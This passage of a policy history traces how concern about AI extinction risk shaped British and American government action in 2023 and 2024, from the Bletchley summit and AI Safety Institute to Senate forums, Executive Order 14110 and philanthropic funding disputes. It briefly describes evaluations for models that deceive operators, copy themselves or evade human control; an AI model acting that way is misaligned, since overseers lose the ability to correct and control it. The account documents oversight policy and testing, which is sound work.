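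In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05.

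They asked the question again in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reported figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, which is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on American readers. But the third experiment included no Britons, so nobody has repeated the British part of the result that suggested distraction.

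Participants in the third experiment considered AI less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and thought existential harm less likely to happen within ten years. They rated the impact of both about equally. The ten-point scale probably failed to capture differences in size, since people seem unlikely to consider the end of humanity no worse than biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi also mention a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A rating out of ten can't be converted into a probability, so we can't tell from these figures whether the public or the researchers are more worried.

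Other studies suggest that the way articles present AI affects readers' opinions. Choi, whose work the Spanish researchers review, found that people took AI's risks more seriously and supported its development less when an article described AI as coming soon. If that is right, a warning that AI could end humanity within a few years should have more effect than the same warning about the end of the century, regardless of the evidence for either date.

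These experiments are a limited test of the distraction charge. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for months. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample only by sex and political views. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but legislators and editors have to choose among dangers because committees have limited time for hearings and newsrooms have a limited number of reporters.

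*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but regards the effect on institutions, including their funding, choice of experts and regulatory priorities, as an open question. For example, a member of parliament may feel just as strongly about biased algorithms after reading about extinction, but still devote the next hearing to superintelligence.

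## Britain's advisers, taskforce and summit, 2023 to 2024

The British government published its delayed white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, the day news of the pause letter broke, so it cannot have been a response to the letter. The paper mentions existential risk only in part of one sentence, in a box about a planned unit for monitoring AI risks across the economy. The unit would look at "'high impact but low probability' risks", such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, welcomed delegations from 27 other countries and the European Union to a summit on the dangers of the most capable models.

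The rest of the white paper was about ordinary uses of AI. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, unless the voluntary version worked well enough. They also wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

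The AI safety community welcomed the one sentence that addressed its concerns. In a response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a researcher on its joint programme with the Leverhulme centre called the new risk unit encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. The unit had been set up by September.

### A taskforce changes its purpose

On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They modelled it on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for computing infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers promised to prioritise safety and reliability, largely because they thought people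 would not adopt AI they distrusted. The announcement contains nothing about extinction or loss of control.

A month later, on 24 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak and his officials in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later, all three men signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. The British government had therefore used the word "existential" in the prime minister's name before that sentence came out, but after meeting three of its signatories.

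Sunak announced the summit in June. Policymakers were by then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). On 18 June, two months after Ian Hogarth's essay on God-like AI, Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* puts safety research first and reports that AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for testing. The taskforce still had the £100 million from April, but in eight weeks its main purpose had moved from using AI to finding out what was dangerous about it.

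It is hard to say who persuaded ministers to make this change. The best clue comes from Hogarth, who wrote that when he arrived the department had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited that researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of what the government did on frontier safety. But this was a chairman praising a colleague, and Hogarth did not identify any decision that Rajkumar changed.

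### Whom the taskforce hired and consulted

The next stage is much better documented because Hogarth published progress reports. In the first, on 7 September, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed seven advisers. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both known for warning of catastrophe. Three were security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and Matt Clifford, an investor who was also preparing the summit for Sunak. Nobody on the board came from the research community that studies AI's present harms.

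The research staff included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth didn't say how many came from each. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. David Krueger, who led an alignment research group at Cambridge, helped plan the research.

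In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named 11 partner organisations. At least four belonged to the safety community:

- ARC Evals, which tests whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help;
- Redwood Research;
- the Center for AI Safety, whose job was to help the taskforce work with other scientists before the summit;
- Apollo Research, which advised on loss of human control.

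The remaining seven included specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity, the research organisation RAND, and a non-profit that seeks public input on AI. By September, an organisation that had published a statement on extinction in May was helping the British government reach the scientists it wanted at its summit.

Three of the four signs of reliance are present here: ministers sought the community's advice, its people took government jobs, and the government brought in the community's organisations to do the work. The government relied on them partly because few others could do that work. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and a department with one specialist would have struggled to start from nothing. The shortage of expertise explains the hiring of evaluators better than it explains the choice of advisers, since many respected AI researchers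 held other views.

The taskforce did recruit one prominent expert on social harms, Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on ethics in machine learning. By February 2024 she was no longer going to become a research director. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that they would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over the work on society. The other new research director was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

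### The wording at Bletchley

Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A week later, in a speech at the Royal Society, he read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in full, then told the audience that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that some experts thought it would never happen, but that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's own developers were warning of it.

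His officials were more guarded in the papers they published alongside the speech. They described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*. They also wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, as DailyAI's *UK report lists potential AI risks and doomsday scenarios* noted. The two statements are compatible, but a minister could use them to justify quite different policies. The UK government had asked outside experts to review the discussion paper, including Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of extinction warnings. The government said the paper did not represent its policy.

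The countries at the summit agreed their statement on 1 November. In its most important sentence, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The signatories, who included the United States, China and the EU, wrote that substantial risks might arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase comes from the safety community's vocabulary and is a diplomatic way of describing loss of control. But they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the obvious danger is people using AI to do harm. In an earlier paragraph they also discussed bias, privacy, human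 rights and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important".

A text that 28 countries and the EU must all accept tends to end up with the mildest wording that anyone insists on, so the word's absence does not show that British drafters rejected it. The countries and the EU resolved to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act", and they recognised that their approaches might differ. They also noted the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, wording close to the title of the British white paper. The text did not require any country to pass a law or any company to stop or delay anything.

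The declaration did far less than the proposals of that spring had called for. It contained neither the pause letter's moratorium nor the ban that Hogarth, now chairman of the government's taskforce, had proposed in his essay. The signatories did adopt one common demand of safety researchers, that developers should test powerful models for dangerous capabilities. Nine companies also agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release. Testing is the best British example of a proposal becoming official policy, though the safety community was not solely responsible, since the companies' heads had also supported outside testing.

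### The institute

On the summit's second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's safety research moved to the new body, while its work on using AI in public services, the main point of the April announcement, stayed with the department.

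Donelan, a cabinet minister, introduced the institute in an official paper to Parliament by quoting I. J. Good, who wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Eleven years earlier, the founders of the Cambridge centre had worried that associations with science fiction would keep serious people away from the subject.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed loss of control as one of four priorities for testing. Evaluators would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The other priorities were misuse, harm to society (including bias and loss of privacy), and whether a model's safeguards could withstand attack. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing companies' models before release.

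Sunak had said in his speech that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", and the institute provided outside testing, but it was not a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe" and had no responsibility for decisions about release. If its staff found that a model could evade human control, they could tell the company and ministers, but they could not stop the company from selling it. They also needed the companies' consent to get access to the models.

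### Bengio's report

Sunak had also proposed that the countries at the summit nominate members of an expert panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They agreed to a version that was easier to set up. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair a group of academics who would summarise existing research, and the attending countries sent representatives to an advisory panel. The institute supplied the secretariat. When the advisory panel first met in early 2024, it had members from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations.

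The AI Safety Institute published an interim version in May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition came out in January 2025, to inform a third summit in Paris. A government list preserved by Longterm Wiki dates the press release to 29 January. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

Bengio had by then advised on the pause letter, signed the extinction statement, sat on the taskforce's board and reviewed the government's discussion paper. His appointment was a clear case of a government relying on someone from the safety community. But the terms of the commission barred the report from making policy recommendations and required it to cover areas of disagreement among scientists. Its later editions give a fair amount of space to people who think loss of control is unlikely.

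### Lobbying, or events?

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke's Politico article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" reported that people connected with effective altruism had gained unusual influence over the government. It described funding ties, a paper on licensing that reached No. 10, and secondments into government, including one from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, later cited the article when arguing that existential worries had "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI.

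Official documents support the general picture better than these details. The taskforce's two reports of 2023 confirm that it hired people from safety organisations and took several of those organisations as partners, but the only secondments they mention are of two people from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input. The reports do not list the partners' donors, so the claims about funding cannot be checked against them. If anyone did urge No. 10 to adopt licensing, they did not persuade Sunak, who said in October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand".

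Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge existential-risk centre, thought that events had changed more than the lobbying. The dates mostly support him. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had been advising government since 2019, and ministers had said in 2021 that they took the long-term risk seriously, without spending much on it. The new developments in the spring of 2023 were GPT-4, the letters and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation. In its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR remarked that a lot had happened in AI since March.

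Events alone can't explain why Britain was the first to set up a state body for testing advanced models, because every government saw the same ones. Part of the reason was that Sunak took a personal interest and wanted Britain to lead on a subject where it had DeepMind and several strong universities. Another was that people in London, Oxford and Cambridge had already spent years preparing answers to the question he was suddenly asking.

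### The critics and the replies

In a briefing on the eve of the summit, the campaign group The Citizens (2023) called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government" and objected that it included several effective altruists. The group thought the government was concentrating on a far-off apocalypse at the expense of real and present risks, and doing so behind closed doors with the technology industry. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

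These complaints are not equally serious. A unit inside a government department will have ties to government, and belief in effective altruism is not a financial interest. The ties to industry deserve more attention, because the taskforce was hiring from companies whose products it would test and its chairman was an AI investor. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, which would include his stake in Anthropic. It added that the taskforce followed the department's usual rules on conflicts of interest, and that ministers answered to Parliament for it. The press release mentioned divestment as one example of the agreed measures but did not list the rest, so outsiders had to take some of this on trust.

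Other critics objected to the summit's "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus", Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reported in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*. Gill himself gave Sunak credit for trying to lead. The government replied that civil society groups would attend, and that the taskforce would demonstrate harm to society as well as misuse and loss of control. After the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that it had succeeded, but wrote that it would all have seemed "quite strange" to anyone who did not believe that technology companies rule the world.

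Two years later, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, made a similar accusation when he attacked Open Philanthropy's role in American policy. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised. That described British politicians fairly, as a Conservative government had led the way. But the reply doesn't address the more modest worry about one donor paying for so much of the field.

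The one piece of direct evidence that the summit delayed other work on AI is a ministerial statement of 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). In it, ministers said they would not reply to the more than 400 responses to the white paper until they could take account of the summit. Their reply covered bias, transparency and redress as well as frontier models. But the delay was fairly short, and ministers had already decided in March, before any of the warnings reached them, not to legislate on those subjects.

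### What never became law

In the sixteen months before Sunak left office in July 2024, his government took the risk of catastrophe more seriously than any before it. It spent money, hired experts and obtained signatures from the United States and China, but it never required an AI company to do anything. When he left, Britain still had no law on frontier AI. The government had not introduced the duty on regulators that it had expected to need, so the white paper's five principles remained guidance. The institute had no statutory powers and could test companies' models only because they had agreed to it. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage risks (Opinio Juris, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025), but these promises were also voluntary.

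In 2025 Sunak took a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted jobs for former ministers, considered whether the post might look like a reward. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found that it could not reasonably be seen as one, because he had made no decisions specific to the company and his only recorded meeting with it in office was the one in May 2023 with all three company heads. But the committee also said that he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to a company like Anthropic, and that people might reasonably suspect the company of buying access.

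It therefore set conditions. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, Sunak was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and he could never use privileged information from his time as a minister. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

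## Washington and Sacramento, 2023 to 2024

Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight days before he met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street and two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction. American politicians later tried to place legal duties on AI developers, which Sunak never did. President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on their largest models, and California's legislature passed a bill that would have required them to guard against catastrophe.

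### Altman's worst fear

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that when the subject turned to jobs, Blumenthal read out the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

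One of the bluntest statements by any company head that AI could end humanity had come up in the Senate, but the chairman had taken it for a remark about employment. Altman answered that he was optimistic about jobs, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then replied that he feared the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen "in a lot of different ways", but he did not mention extinction.

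Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. He also wanted a new agency and independent audits, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked instead for "precision regulation", in which Congress would set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and leave the technology itself alone. Licensing makes sense if a model could be dangerous whatever its buyers intend, but IBM's approach makes more sense if the danger comes from how people use it. Most of the American argument over the next sixteen months was between these two positions.

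The Hill noted that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions. By that autumn, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had published a licensing plan that resembled Altman's suggestion. Because Altman ran a company, the resemblance is better evidence of industry influence than of reliance on the AI safety community.

### Thirty seconds on doom

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine private "Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together who attended and what they discussed. The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios".

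Seventeen people took part. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to warn of the danger. Andrew Ng, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation were known sceptics or opponents of strict rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, each sent someone.

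In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and banned comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. He then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)". Bourgon's p(doom) was in double digits, though he told Miller that the odds of a coin flip or Russian roulette would be unacceptable. Russell rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. Omaar compared the risk to that of physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

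Several participants answered zero. Russell told Miller that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. Nobody published the answers, so outsiders can't check his claim. Financial interest is at best a partial explanation, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also had plenty at stake, yet had signed the extinction statement.

Participants seem to have disagreed more in their written statements than in conversation. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the methods of the past fifty years would not be enough. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) criticized fears of "God-like AI", the phrase Ian Hogarth had made popular that spring, and called talk of developers playing God misleading.

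Schumer closed the meeting by calling progress in alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems" and saying the federal government had a role in it (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). A Senate leader had adopted the safety community's vocabulary and its view of the problem. But the solution he named was research, as the open letter of January 2015 had requested. He also thought that competition among developers who share their models could make AI safer, a view many in that community reject.

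Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any of the doomsday forum, while five attended some of the forum on national security held the same day. Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been fairly calm, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. By the end of the month he was calling a comprehensive, bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious", Fortune (2023) reported. The hosts handed the subject to the Senate's committees, and Congress passed no law on advanced AI before its term ended in January 2025.

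### The executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. He did not need Congress to approve it. Much of the order concerns workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The claim about losing control of AI is in section 3, among the definitions.

The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Two of its three examples of such risks are forms of misuse: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", describes loss of control. The definition does not mention extinction or existential risk.

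Developers of such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their models' security, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. They did not have to run those tests or get permission to train or sell anything.

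The order set an interim reporting threshold for models of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of that threshold, so the reporting requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

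The threshold measures how much goes into training a model rather than how dangerous the model is. Its advantage is that a company knows before training whether a model will cross it, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

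### RAND's part in the drafting

By then Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In October 2023 he told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

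Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees technology, wrote to Matheny about this in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting duties. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made in Senate testimony on 19 September 2023. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

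This is the best American evidence of a proposal reaching official text, because it includes a dated proposal, the names of people who carried it and a document that followed. It does not include a draft from before RAND's suggestions to compare with a later one. The six matching recommendations prove less than Cruz implied, because Alstott may have been recommending things he knew officials already planned. He had worked in the White House, and he testified only six weeks before Biden signed.

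Cruz was also a hostile source. He presented section 4 as a plan to control speech, although its reporting requirements concern training, security and testing. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He wrote that Matheny was one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic. Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order but stepped down that December.

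Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Most of this, $10.5 million, came in October, and Matheny could spend it as he chose, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for studying China and a research fund. The October gift came too late to pay for much work on an order signed that month, but an earlier gift, in April, came early enough to do so. Open Philanthropy gave Matheny another $2.5 million to allocate in 2024.

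Some RAND employees worried that their institution had become a vehicle for effective altruism. RAND said the money did not affect the substance of its recommendations. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who broke the story, told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming a subject. But he said it funded so many organisations that policy experts who doubted the focus on existential risk were reluctant to criticise it on the record. If he was right, officials heard less disagreement than there was, even though nobody had told researchers what to conclude.

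### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, which can keep paying them. Critics of the safety community's role in Washington often cite the law, but who paid the specialists varied.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published documents about one of the earliest loans, which it had obtained under freedom-of-information law. While at the White House, Matheny used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money ultimately came from taxpayers and not from CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy.

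Buchanan's best-known work was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, and its critics see a policy that benefits a donor's investment and was made by people the donor had once funded. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also noted that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. Support for export controls is weak evidence of belief in existential risk, because many people support them only to stay ahead of the Chinese military.

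The Horizon fellowships were closer to what the critics had in mind. They began as a programme of Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 to support the 2022 fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme and then turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He explained the scheme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training, found a government office or think tank that wanted them, and worked there for a year or two. Horizon paid most of them $105,000 a year, and recent graduates $70,000.

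The fellows went to influential offices. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings that October. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's three partners in the forums, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

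### Hidden influence

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the arrangement was a conflict of interest that amounted to the AI industry placing staff in Congress to write its own rules.

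"Covert" is too strong a word, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. The rest of Horizon's money is harder to trace. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of it in 2023. Nearly 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to name the people whose money they pass on. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the filings.

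Horizon's main defence was that it takes no positions on policy and that host offices decide what fellows do. Zwetsloot said Horizon would turn away any donor who hoped to buy a particular outcome. Fellows' work ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to helping run a federal programme of free Covid tests. Some fellows published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

All of this counts against the idea that fellows took orders, but a funder can have influence by choosing whom to train. When Open Philanthropy advertised the original fellowship, it described managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI as one of its top priorities, and it sought people "interested in our priority areas". A senator who wanted help with AI could therefore get a capable assistant at no cost, and that assistant was more likely than most to have thought about catastrophe.

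Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded on the donors' behalf in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said people had derided the group's work on pandemics as speculative until Covid arrived, and the group then wished it had done more. Data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be scarce. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and denied wanting to hide it. He defended the choice of subject but did not defend the concentration of funding.

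No published document shows a fellow inserting a clause about existential risk into a bill. The doomsday forum can be explained without the fellows, although three of its four hosts had them. Schumer, the fourth host, had put the topic on his list in June, and the public letters of that spring are enough to explain why. He mentioned the pause letter in his opening remarks.

### Christiano's appointment

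Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for weights and measures. On 16 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had founded the research group whose evaluation team later advised Britain's taskforce.

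SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Paul Christiano an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline because he had once put the chance of doom at 50%. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that his expected appointment outraged NIST employees, who feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. That report relied on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many employees felt this way.

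The appointment is firm evidence of staff placement at a senior level, but it was less of a takeover than the headlines suggested. Raimondo's other choices that day included Rob Reich, a political philosopher from Stanford, and Mark Latonero, a specialist in technology and human rights. Congress had allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute, about a tenth of what Britain had promised its taskforce. Like its British counterpart, the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model.

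### The companies organise

By the time Christiano started work, the mood in Congress was changing. Politico reported that spring that IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that AI was far more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would give China America's lead.

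The campaign's main members had obvious interests. Licensing might have stopped Meta from giving its models away, Nvidia sells the chips that large training runs need, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would struggle to pay for compliance. IBM had favoured regulating uses instead of models since the Altman hearing. These interests don't make the members' arguments wrong, just as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic didn't make Open Philanthropy's arguments wrong.

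Each side thought the other had more money. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that funding for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. By Lazzaro's figures, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' total covers every subject from taxes to privacy, but that total shows how much lobbying capacity the industry could turn to AI once it chose to.

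Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of a new House task force on AI, had months of conversations with IBM and its allies. In April 2024 he called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic. He added that AI could do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots" seizing control. He was rejecting the version of the claim that Huw Price had tried to correct in 2012 with his gorilla comparison.

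Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chairman, is a better test of what lobbying achieved, because he had once been alarmed about AI. Early in 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by it and called for regulation. In April he introduced a bill with Senator Ed Markey and others to prevent AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

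That November Lieu attended a Capitol Hill screening of a Future of Life Institute film about AI starting a nuclear war. Emilia Javorsky of the institute urged him to restrict the open release of AI models, but he would not commit. Minutes later he told Politico that he believed the people warning of existential threats were sincere, but was not sure they were right. He also wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. The following spring he told Politico that before legislating he would have to know which specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

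Politico presented Lieu as one of the lawmakers whom the new lobbying had helped to cool. The dates only partly support this, because he voiced his main doubts in November 2023, before the 2024 campaign was fully under way. His own explanation is at least as plausible. The nuclear bill had named a specific disaster and a rule that would prevent it, whereas Javorsky was asking him to restrict a whole way of publishing software because of what future models might do. Lobbyists may have made it easier for him to refuse.

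Lieu's record also shows why belief and action should be considered separately. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with nuclear war, and within a year he was declining to support laws against it. He could do that without changing his mind about the statement, because it contained no call for legislation. In 2026 he introduced an AI bill.

### California's SB 1047

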